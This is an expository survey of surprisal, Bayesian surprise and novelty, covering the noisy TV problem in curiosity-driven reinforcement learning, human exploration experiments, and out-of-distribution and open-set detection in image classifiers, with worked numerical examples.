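Suppose deer appear in 1 in 10 photographs of forests and 1 in 1,000 photographs of streets. With natural logarithms, a deer has a surprisal of 2.3 in a forest and 6.9 in a street. Linguists use the same formula for words. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone et al., 2016) reports that a word's surprisal correlates with how long people take to read it.

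Bayesian surprise measures how much an input changes the learner's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who has several hypotheses $M$ about the world and gives each a prior probability $P(M)$. New data $D$ change these to $P(M|D)$ by Bayes' rule. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which for a finite list of hypotheses is

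$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M|D) \log \frac{P(M|D)}{P(M)}$$

It is zero if the data leave every belief unchanged.

Television static shows the difference between the two measures. Suppose a television has ten pixels, each black or white. A viewer turns it on, 99% sure of seeing a programme, in which each pixel has a 10% chance of changing between frames. The viewer gives a 1% chance to static, in which each pixel has a 50% chance of changing. The television is showing static, and five pixels change in every frame. Any particular frame has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under static, while a particular frame with five changes has a probability of about 1 in 169,000 under a programme.

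| Frame | Belief in static afterwards | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 11.07 | 2.22 | 8.84 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 7.40 | 0.45 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 99.998% | 6.94 | 0.003 | 6.93 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 6.93 | 0.00002 | 6.93 |

Bayesian surprise disappears within a few frames because the viewer has nothing left to learn. Surprisal never falls below 6.93, the logarithm of 1,024, because even a viewer who is certain the screen shows static can't predict which pixels will change. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses surprisal as the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty about the data that remains after the viewer's beliefs have changed. The last column gives that remaining uncertainty.

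An improbable event may also cause no Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi consider data that are very improbable under both of an observer's two hypotheses. For example, someone who is wondering only whether it will rain tomorrow sees a deer in the street. If the chance of seeing a deer was one in a million whether or not it will rain, the sighting has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it leaves the forecast unchanged. The Bayesian surprise would have been high if the observer had also been wondering whether deer live nearby. Bayesian surprise therefore depends on which hypotheses the observer is considering.

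Itti and Baldi tested Bayesian surprise by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched short videos. Of 10,192 eye movements, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure rose to 84%. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze almost 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers in features such as colour and motion. A light that keeps blinking, for example, remains an outlier against a still background but soon stops being surprising.

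For hearing, however, *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* reports that surprisal was a good predictor of how unpredictable listeners rated a whole sequence, while Bayesian surprise was much worse. This doesn't contradict the result for gaze, because people should rate static as highly unpredictable however long it lasts, but they may soon stop looking at it.

### The noisy TV problem

Some artificial agents learn by trial and error from rewards, which may be rare. In a maze, for example, the only reward may be at the exit. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself when it finds something new or unexpected. The total reward at time $t$ is

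$$r_t = r_t^e + \beta r_t^i$$

where $r_t^e$ comes from the environment, $r_t^i$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is its weight. If the intrinsic reward is the agent's prediction error, an agent that finds a television showing static may stay in front of it forever, because its predictions never improve. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Rewarding novelty instead doesn't necessarily help. If an agent compares raw pixels, almost every frame of static is new to it. The frames become familiar only if the agent's representation treats them all as "static".

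In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe the problem as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors. Many remedies try to reward the agent only for epistemic uncertainty, but telling the two apart can take a lot of data, and the agent may spend its time on noise until it can.

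Hou and colleagues reward improvement in the agent's predictions:

$$r_t^i = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^{(\tau-1)}] - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}$$

Here $\varepsilon^{(\tau)}$ is the logarithm of the current model's squared error, and the first term is the error expected from the model before its last update. If the squared error on static is 10 both before and after the update, the reward is zero. If the squared error in an unexplored corridor falls from 4 to 3, the reward is $\ln 4 - \ln 3$, or 0.29. A second network estimates the first term as an average, because a single comparison with the old model can be negative by chance even when the agent has learned something.

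They compared this reward with several others on a simulated car that has to explore a valley. In the noisy version, one action freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible position-speed combinations the agent visited, averaged over five runs, for six of the seven methods.

| What the agent finds rewarding | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
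| Improvement in its predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from states already visited in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error in matching a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in predicting features it can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding improvement worked best when there was noise, although its lead over rewarding disagreement was smaller than the variation between runs. Several other methods explored more when there was no noise.

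Barto and colleagues report that Schmidhuber and others proposed a "curiosity reward" in the mid-1990s that was equivalent to Bayesian surprise, so the reward would fade both where the agent had learned everything and where there was nothing to learn. Agents that work with images need a lot of computation to calculate Bayesian surprise exactly, so recent research looks for substitutes that need less. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) also rewards improvement in prediction and tests this reward in a grid world where half the cells show fixed patterns and the rest show unlearnable noise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) treats a reward for the system's own improvement as a defining feature of computational curiosity.

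### Counting states and transitions

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, measured novelty and surprise separately in people who were exploring an environment with 11 states. They defined the novelty of a state $s$ as

$$N(s) = -\ln \frac{C_s + 1}{\sum_{s'} C_{s'} + 11}$$

where $C_s$ is the number of times the person has visited it. Surprise depends instead on the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$:

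$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{C_{s,a \to s'} + \epsilon}{C_{s,a} + 11\epsilon}$$

Here $C_{s,a}$ counts how often the person has taken that action in that state, $C_{s,a \to s'}$ counts how often it led to $s'$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the probability of untested outcomes above zero.

Suppose a person has made 200 observations and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

| State | Earlier visits | Novelty | Action that led there | Surprisal |
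|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | −ln(100/211) = 0.75 | led elsewhere all 49 times before | −ln(0.1/50.1) = 6.2 |
| B | 0 | −ln(1/211) = 5.35 | never tried before | −ln(0.1/1.1) = 2.4 |

State A is familiar but very surprising, because the person had good reason to expect something else. It is more surprising than state B, which is much more novel. After an untried action, all 11 states are equally likely, each with a surprisal of 2.4, so no result could have broken an expectation.

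Xu and colleagues' own measure of surprise is $1/p$ multiplied by a constant, here 1/11, so it ranks events in the same order as surprisal. It is 45.5 for A and 1 for B. In their model, a high value makes the learner discount its old counts. It multiplies the counts for that action by $1 - \gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1 + mS}$$

$S$ is the surprise and $m$ reflects how changeable the learner assumes the world is. If $m$ is 0.1, the arrival at A cuts the 49 old observations to the equivalent of about 9. The learner then gives A a 10% chance of following the same action next time, compared with 2% if it had kept the full count. The novelty of A hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.74, because novelty is calculated from the exact number of visits. A sudden change can therefore make an expected event surprising at once, but a familiar state takes a long time to become novel again.

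Novelty here means rarity, which is close to the low-density test for outliers. Xu and colleagues showed the participants every image before the experiment, so none of the images was novel by the memory test. The 1 in the numerator of the novelty formula can represent that first viewing.

### The experiment with swapped images

Twelve people clicked through images on a screen to find a goal image. Each of the ten other images had four grey discs below it, and clicking a given disc always led to the same next image. Seven images formed a path to the goal, and the other three were traps. From an image on the path, one disc led a step closer to the goal, two led to traps and one left the person in place. From a trap, only one disc led back to the start of the path.

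The participants had to find the goal ten times. Their first search took 118 clicks on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000, and they soon needed fewer than 20. After the fifth success, Xu and colleagues swapped the third and seventh images on the path without telling anyone. The next search took 68 clicks on average.

Xu and colleagues compared their model, which treats novelty as a reward and uses surprise to set the speed of learning, with 11 alternatives and random choice. In the first search, it correctly predicted 51% of clicks, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 46% for the best model that sought uncertain outcomes and 36% for the best model that initially assumed untried actions were good. Because people kept falling into the traps, these quickly lost their novelty, while the images near the goal stayed the most novel. Seeking novelty therefore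 led people towards the goal before they knew where it was.

Surprise explained how quickly people relearned the path after the swap. In the fitted model, people learned more than eight times faster from a very surprising result than from an expected one. Models with a constant learning speed explained these choices less well. However, the models that sought uncertainty, which used surprisal as their reward, explained poorly what people looked for.

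The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and had usable data from ten participants. Surprise correlated with the signal about 300 milliseconds after an image appeared, while novelty began to correlate with it at about 200 milliseconds. When all the variables were analyzed together, novelty and surprise each made a separate contribution at around 300 milliseconds, but the effects of novelty before and after that were no longer significant.

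The study had only 12 participants, aged 20 to 26, and usable EEG data from ten of them. Xu and colleagues showed that their method could identify the correct model from the simulated choices of 12 people. That supports their comparison of models, but it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. The traps also made novelty an unusually good guide. Xu and colleagues suggest that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better by seeking uncertainty.

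In a later study by the same group, *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues made novelty a poor guide. They analysed 57 people in an environment of 61 images. Fifty of the images formed a random zone, where two of the three discs led to another image in the zone, chosen at random. The environment had three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice everyone found the same goal each time, and its value differed between groups.

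Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had a reason to keep looking for a better one. Their searches did not get shorter over the last four episodes, and they kept returning to the random zone. An agent that sought Bayesian surprise would have explored the zone less once it had learned that the zone was random. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the zone, although no better reward existed. Novelty-seeking again fitted people's choices best, followed by information-seeking and then surprise-seeking.

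These results suggest that people can be susceptible to the noisy TV problem, which many researchers had doubted. They also seem to conflict with the finding that inspired Hou and colleagues, that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. The tasks differ, though. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare theirs to switching channels or scrolling through videos, not to watching a grey flicker. They also warn that their model, with about 30 parameters, is better at summarising behaviour than at showing how people think.

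### Oddball studies

Neuroscientists often study "novelty" with oddball experiments, in which a rare sound interrupts a series of identical ones. The brain responds to the rare sound with a positive wave called the P300, and researchers call one component of it the "novelty P3". Barto and colleagues think this name is wrong because the sound can be surprising without being novel. In one experiment, for example, a cow's moo interrupts a series of tones. The participants have all heard cows before, but they don't expect to hear one after a run of tones.

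Barto and colleagues make the same argument about dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. Dopamine neurons respond to sudden lights and sounds, and researchers called these "novelty" responses because they fade with repetition. But the responses typically persist over many presentations, after which a simple flash is hardly novel. Animals also learn to press a bar that turns a light off about as readily as one that turns it on. Turning a light off presents no new stimulus, so Barto and colleagues conclude that the animals respond to an unexpected change.

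Whether researchers call a brain response "novelty" or "surprise" affects what they look for. If the brain is responding to surprise, some circuit must supply the prediction. Barto and colleagues suspect that nobody had looked for such a circuit because everyone thought of the responses as novelty.

Their rereading of the oddball studies is convincing if novelty means absence from memory. But the moo is novel by Xu and colleagues' measure because it is rare within the experiment. The EEG results suggest that rarity and surprise both affect the signal at around 300 milliseconds. An ordinary oddball experiment can't separate the two because the rare sound is also the unexpected one. If the moo came after every ninth tone, it would still be rare, but listeners would soon expect it.

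### Does surprise always accompany novelty?

Surprise can occur without novelty, as with the locked car door. But Barto and colleagues suggest that novelty is "perhaps always" accompanied by surprise. If an agent is always predicting what it will meet next, it can't have predicted something it has no memory of. It must have predicted something else, and the novel input breaks that prediction. They accept that this argument depends on whether animals are always expecting something.

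Xu and colleagues offer a counterexample in which you come home to find the fridge gone because your flatmate has sent it for repair. You are surprised unless you were told in advance, in which case the kitchen without a fridge is still new to you, but you expected it.

Under Goel and colleagues' definition, nothing is novel if the agent has already worked it out. The kitchen isn't novel either by that definition, since you could picture it from what you had heard. But it is novel under the memory test, because you have never seen it like this, and Barto and colleagues' own account of novelty relies on memory.

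An example with insects avoids this reply. Suppose a trap in Zhou's forest has caught 100 insects, and 30 species appear exactly once among them. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next insect belongs to a species not yet in the sample:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{\text{number of species seen once}}{\text{number of insects}} = \frac{30}{100}$$

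We can see why this works by taking each insect out of the sample in turn and looking for its species among the other 99. Thirty of the 100 insects have no match. Each of those would have been new to somebody who had seen only the rest, so about 30% of insects should be new at this stage. The estimate assumes that the trap samples the same population throughout.

An entomologist who knows this has good reason to expect new species. The surprisal of "a new species" is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the most common known species accounts for 10 of the 100 insects, its surprisal is about 2.3. The next insect is therefore less surprising if it belongs to a new species than if it belongs to the most common known one. The new species is still novel under both definitions, because the entomologist can't work out in advance what it will look like.

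A new species breaks none of the entomologist's expectations at the level of detail at which the entomologist forms them. Barto and colleagues could answer that 30% is the combined chance of all the missing species, and that any particular one is much less likely. A green beetle with a certain pattern of spots might have a surprisal of 8. But almost any event is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, as every frame of static is. If that were enough for surprise, familiar events would always be surprising too, and the claim would not be specific to novel ones.

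Novelty is most likely to cause surprise when the learner hasn't allowed for it. A closed-world learner gives a new species a probability of zero, so seeing one has infinite surprisal. A learner that uses the Good–Turing estimate expects new species about as often as they arrive, and it has to compare each insect with its memory to tell which ones belong to a new species.

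## When a known label is right for an unfamiliar input

An insect that matches nothing in the entomologist's memory may still belong to a known species, so comparing it with memory can wrongly flag it as unknown. A caterpillar, for example, looks nothing like the adult moths of its species. Similarly, "horse" is the right label for a horse of a breed the learner has never met, "cat" is right for a cartoon cat, and "enlarged heart" may be right for an X-ray from a new hospital whose machine makes darker images. These unfamiliar inputs aren't unknown instances, because the learner already has the correct class for each.

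### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct label. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

$$p_{train}(x) \neq p_{test}(x) \quad \text{while} \quad p_{train}(y \mid x) = p_{test}(y \mid x)$$

The mix of inputs changes between training and use, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Cartoons may be rare in training and common in use, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is "cat" in both. The learner may still get the label wrong, since a network trained only on photographs may never have learned what a drawn cat looks like.

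Semantic shift occurs when testing includes classes that were absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* writes the new labels as $\mathcal{Y}_{test} \setminus \mathcal{Y}_{train}$. Anthony and colleagues add that the distribution of inputs stays roughly the same, but new classes often appear against new backgrounds, as zebras do against grassland. *COOkeD* (2025) therefore separates "near-OOD" test sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from "far-OOD" test sets, which also look different in other ways.

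A novelty score doesn't always distinguish the two shifts. Learner B measures animals by height and stripes, and its known horses have a mean height of 150 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An unstriped Shetland pony 105 cm tall is 4.5 standard deviations from the horses and 5.5 from the dogs, so its novelty score is 4.5. An unstriped donkey of the same height gets the same score. A threshold of 3 flags both animals and a threshold of 5 accepts both as horses, but only the pony is a horse. B could separate them if it also measured ear length, which differs much more between horses and donkeys than between breeds of horse.

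Learned features can also make an obvious difference hard to detect. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions using images without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag images with ink on the skin, which doesn't change the diagnosis. For one network, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.80 for red ink but only 0.52 for green, purple or black ink. Most of the 40 detectors they studied did worse when the marks looked less like a lesion, which is usually reddish. Their explanation is that these colour differences lie along directions in which the network's features already vary a lot among known images. Mahalanobis distance discounts these directions, just as z-scores discounted the zebra's height because horses vary so much in height.

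### Known at a coarse level, new at a fine one

Whether a known label fits also depends on how specific the label has to be. The hotel robot can correctly label David, a stranger, as a person without being able to identify him, so he is novel to the robot only when the label has to specify which person he is.

A distance rule can wrongly reject a member of a known class. Barto and colleagues discuss Berlyne's example of a man who is taller than any the observer has seen. Suppose the men the observer knows average 175 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. A man of 230 cm is almost 8 standard deviations above that average, so the rule would assign him to no known class. The observer, however, calls him a man and places him at the top of a familiar scale of height. People know that height can vary without turning a man into something else, but the rule uses only the spread of the heights observed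 so far.

The right level of category depends on what the detector is for. A detector for new species should ignore differences between breeds, as in Li and colleagues' example of dogs and cats, but a detector for new breeds can't.

### Classifiers that back off to a coarser label

A hierarchical classifier arranges its classes in a tree, such as animal, dog, beagle, and gives a broader label when it can't support a specific one. *A novel approach to navigate the taxonomic hierarchy* (2025) describes a classifier for medicinal plants that works down from phylum to species and stops when its confidence falls below 0.6. A plant of an unknown species may therefore still get the right genus.

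Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets a penny-farthing. "Slow-moving vehicle" would be a more useful answer than either "moped" or "unknown". Their method has four steps:

1. They train a separate network for each level of the tree.
2. They add an "unknown" option to each branch. Its score is the probability that the next network down gives to classes outside the branch, plus the entropy of its probabilities inside the branch, which is high when several classes look equally likely.
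3. They scale the scores in each branch to add up to 1, then multiply them down the tree.
4. They choose the answer with the lowest expected distance from the truth, measured in steps along the tree.

Suppose the input is a dog of an unknown breed. The upper network gives 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat". The lower network gives 40% to beagle, 30% to poodle and 30% to cat breeds. The score for "unknown dog" is 0.30 plus an entropy of 0.68, or 0.98. The two known dog breeds total 0.70, so "unknown dog" gets 0.98/1.68, or 58%, of the dog branch. Multiplying by the 90% for "dog" gives 53% overall, so the answer is "dog".

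The last step can also choose "dog" when a known breed is the most probable answer. If the chances are 40% beagle, 35% poodle and 25% unknown breed, "beagle" is on average 0.95 steps from the truth and "dog" is 0.75. A coarse answer therefore doesn't prove that the class is new, because the classifier may just be unable to choose between two breeds it knows.

Wallin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 721 known and 289 unknown classes of living things (the iNaturalist 2019 collection). An ordinary classifier got 72.4% of known inputs exactly right but no unknown ones, because it could only name known species. The new method placed 35.6% of unknown inputs at the correct level and branch, but got only 57.7% of known inputs exactly right. Its answers for known inputs were still slightly closer to the truth on average, at 0.78 steps away instead of 0.85, because many of its inexact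 answers were correct but vague.

A method from November 2026 does better with extra training data. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, consider a classifier trained on two merged datasets, one of which labels some ships "container ship" while the other labels every cargo ship just "cargo ship". Bulk carriers appear only in the second dataset, so the classifier sees pictures of them but never their specific name. When an image is labelled "cargo ship", standard training scores the classifier on the total probability it gives to all types of cargo ship. This doesn't reward it for leaving the type open, and it ends up calling bulk carriers container ships.

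Arbor adds the option "cargo ship, unknown type" and scores a "cargo ship" label by

$$p_{\text{unknown type}} + \hat{q} \sum p_{\text{known types}}$$

where $\hat{q}$ is the estimated share of pictures of known types that carry only the coarse label. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.9, a bulk carrier scores 1 when the classifier chooses "unknown type" and 0.9 when it chooses "container ship", so training favours the first. Container ships with coarse labels get the same push, but the one in ten that has a full label pulls them back.

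When 90% of the labels were coarse, Arbor assigned 76–85% of images from unnamed classes to the right broader class in collections of cars, birds and aircraft. Seven other hierarchical classifiers reached at most 17%. On iNaturalist 2019, Arbor reached 68%, against 46% for the next best method. These results aren't directly comparable with Wallin and colleagues' 35.6%, because the unknown classes in that study were absent from training. Arbor also gives a broader class too often when the exact class is known. It gave the exact class for 61% of known cars, compared with 77% for the best ordinary classifier.

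Mohammad and Younis assume that whether a picture gets a coarse label depends only on its class. When they used labels that were already coarse, perhaps because the photographs were hard to identify, an older method recognised more new species than Arbor (56% against 49%). If the tree omits a class, Arbor gives pictures of that class the label of a related known class.

### The choice between generalising and flagging

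A system without a suitable coarse label has to choose between generalising, which means applying a known label anyway, and flagging the input as unfamiliar. Training it to do one can make it worse at the other. In a technique called outlier exposure, engineers show a classifier outside images during training and teach it to be unsure about them. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\ell(f(x), y)] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[\ell(f(x'), u)]$$

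where $\ell$ measures how far the classifier's probabilities $f$ are from a target. For a known image the target is the correct label $y$. For an outside image it is $u$, which gives every class the same probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the outside images matter.

Li and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another with outlier exposure. They tested both on images of the same classes from other collections and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy under these covariate shifts by over 10% and also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. But it improved detection of most of the unknown classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside images used in training.

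Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that some leading detection methods lost about 15% in accuracy when the images contained slight noise. They also proved a lower limit on a classifier's error under covariate shift:

$$\text{error} \geq C - \sqrt{2}\; \mathbb{E}[L_{reg} - \log K]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes and $C$ is a constant for a given setting. $L_{reg}$ is the detection loss on unknown classes, which reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the classifier gives every class the same probability. As training approaches that minimum, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower limit on the error rises. The quantity $d$ measures how differently classifiers of this type can treat the two kinds of shifted input. If $d$ is large, the limit is too low to matter, and a classifier can be unsure about unknown classes while staying confident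 about unfamiliar members of known ones. The pony and the donkey are the opposite case, because B's features don't distinguish them at all.

Zhang and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by training separate measures of uncertainty for the two tasks. They report leading detection results with no loss of accuracy under covariate shift. So part of the problem seems to come from using one set of probabilities both to choose a label and to raise an alarm. Separate measures still wouldn't help B, which needs a feature such as ear length.

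### Tests that score both abilities

When a test takes its unknown images from a different collection, a detector can do well just by picking up the change in style. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) removes this clue. It divides the 1,000 ImageNet classes into known and unknown halves, with closely related classes in opposite halves, such as the dalmatian (known) and the Great Pyrenees (unknown). It then adds artistic renditions and corrupted images to both halves. A good detector has to accept a drawing of a dalmatian and reject a drawing of a Great Pyrenees.

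Nine detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81 without the added covariate shift. The shift lowered every detector's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07.

Noda and colleagues also used two collections in which the shift occurs naturally: wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, and satellite images from different years. The table compares CLIP before and after training on 16 images per known class, using the same novelty score for both. Accuracy is measured on known classes under covariate shift.

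| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 15% | 41% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Satellite | 23% | 40% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Training made CLIP much better at naming the known animals but worse at detecting unknown ones. On the satellite images it improved both, but detection was still close to guessing. Accuracy on known classes alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a system will detect new ones.

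### Should a detector flag covariate shift at all?

*COOkeD* treats inputs with covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model that can handle noisy images or scans from another hospital than one that only flags them. They add that engineers design networks to ignore such changes, so it makes little sense to look for signs of covariate shift in a network's predictions. In a new hospital, every scan comes from a new source, so a perfect detector of covariate shift would flag them all and make the classifier useless there.

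The argument for flagging is about safety. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shift because it can make a network's results unreliable. Anthony and colleagues point out that a shift can hide or distort what a doctor needs to see, even though the possible diagnoses are the same. If ink covers a lesion, the image may no longer show enough for a diagnosis, but the network may still give one with high confidence. Privacy rules and cost make it impractical to collect training images of every such artefact, and a hospital's records don't show which images contain ink.

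The two sides are partly talking about different shifts. Li and colleagues mean mild ones, while Anthony and colleagues accept that shifts range from harmless to disabling, with no agreed boundary between the two. Usage varies even within a single benchmark, *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a collection of face images that counts covariate shift as out-of-distribution in one task and as in-distribution in another. Yang and colleagues ask anyone who wants to detect such shifts to explain what purpose detection serves.

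A system can also give an unfamiliar input a known label and flag it as unfamiliar. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) recommends pairing classifiers that work well despite covariate shift with a way to detect the shift. A hospital's system could then report "no enlarged heart" and add that the scan is unlike those it learned from. The warning would be more useful if it appeared only when the diagnosis was in doubt.

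According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Averly and Chao propose a rule that comes close to this. They treat a shifted input as in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. A foggy photograph can then be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another, so the result depends on the learner. *OODBench* (2026) describes a broader move in the same direction, from detecting new classes to detecting any input that a model will get wrong.

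Anthony and colleagues object that a model can be right by coincidence. If most lesions are benign, a network that can't detect the lesion under the ink will usually be right if it answers "benign", and a rule that accepts correctly classified inputs would accept most of those images. Testing the network on malignant lesions under ink would reveal the problem, because "benign" is the wrong answer for them.

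## When the known label is wrong: forced choice and what novelty detectors measure

A classifier can also be confident in a known label when no known label fits. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Boult and colleagues would call each of these dogs an ignored novelty. The mistake comes from the way a classifier turns scores into probabilities and from the narrow set of features it learns.

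### Softmax and forced choice

For a classifier with $K$ known classes and a score $s_k$ for each, the softmax shares are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 1, 2 and 8 have exponentials of about 2.7, 7.4 and 2,981, so the third class gets 2,981/2,991, or 99.7%. Scores of −9, −8 and −2 are low for every class, but they also give the third class 99.7%. Each score is 10 lower than before, which divides every exponential by $e^{10}$. This factor cancels, so the percentages depend only on the differences between the scores.

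No share is assigned to "none of these", so the third class's 99.7% means only that this class is almost certainly right if one of the three is right.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low share for every class, so a threshold that rejects inputs with low shares would miss most of them. In the paper's examples, a network labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead". New classes that closely resemble known ones are especially likely to get a confident wrong label, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

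Bendale and Boult's own method, OpenMax, uses the whole pattern of class scores. An image of a real hammerhead also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, so OpenMax stores the average pattern for each class. It then estimates how unusual a new input's distance from that average is, and uses the result to add a probability for "unknown". This catches many artificial images designed to score highly as a hammerhead, because their other scores are wrong. But an unknown species of shark may produce nearly the right pattern and be accepted as a hammerhead. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenMax was little better than a good ordinary classifier.

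### Features that training leaves out

A better formula can't help if the network's features don't distinguish the unknown input from a known class. Li and colleagues trained a larger network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They used the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The network hadn't needed to tell cats from dogs during training, just as the learner that measured only height hadn't needed to tell zebras from horses.

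Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove an extreme version of this for networks that learn from a single kind of image, such as X-rays. They assume that training minimises

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ its representation and $y$ its label. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between a simple representation and a useful one. Every training image is an X-ray, so features that show an image is an X-ray don't help to predict the disease. Storing them would increase the first term without improving the second. The best representation therefore contains no information about them, and the network can't detect that a photograph of a shoe isn't an X-ray.

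Real networks don't discard everything. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the 95% setting. That is very poor for images so different from the training data, but a detector with no information would have accepted 95%. A follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), examined the directions in feature space that training had suppressed. In 38 of 40 normally trained networks, unknown images still had more activity in those directions than known ones. But the signal was weak, and distance scores gave it little weight compared with the large differences between known classes.

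### What each detector measures

Most detectors built on a classifier use either its class scores or its features. Three common scores use only the class scores:

- The maximum softmax probability is the largest share, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used as their baseline. It answers the question "How clearly does one known class beat the others?"
- The maximum logit is the highest class score before softmax ("logit" is the usual name for such a score). It answers "How strong is the evidence for the best known class?"
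- The energy score is $\log \sum_k e^{s_k}$, up to a sign. It answers "How strong is the evidence for the known classes taken together?"

These scores can disagree about the same input.

| Class scores | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8 | 99.7% | 8 | 8.0 |
| −9, −8, −2 | 99.7% | −2 | −2.0 |
| 1, 8, 8 | 50% | 8 | 8.7 |

The second input has little evidence for any class, which is clear from the other two scores but not from the softmax probability. The third could be a photograph of a cat beside a dog, both known classes. Its softmax probability is low because two labels fit, but its energy score is the highest of the three.

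Li and colleagues found many such photographs in ImageNet. Using labels from human annotators, they selected known images that fit several classes and compared them with images from unknown classes. Scores based on uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, because the network's predictions were uncertain for both. The network could also make confident predictions on unknown images. Its confidence on close-up photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, looked the same as on known images.

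They then tested 14 networks on three collections of unknown images. On average, most unknown images passed as known. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the shares.

A similar test with text is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% setting, it accepted at least 95% of examples from a collection based on image captions. But those examples involve the same task and the same three labels, so accepting them may be correct.

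Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. It measures how far an input is from the nearest known class, relative to how much the known features vary. It fails when the unknown features overlap with known ones, as with the dogs. It can also fail when they differ in only a few directions, if the distance also adds up hundreds of irrelevant ones.

Hybrid detectors combine features with class scores. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability. The combined score helped some networks detect textures, but it had no clear advantage over one score alone on the other two collections.

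### The oracle test

A detector may fail because the features lack the necessary information or because its score uses them badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took the features of four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on labelled examples of both known and unknown images, information a detector wouldn't have in practice. They then tested it on other images from the same collections. They counted the oracle's remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

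In a second test, they still used Mahalanobis distance but computed it only along the main directions of variation in the known and unknown images combined. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and kept the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

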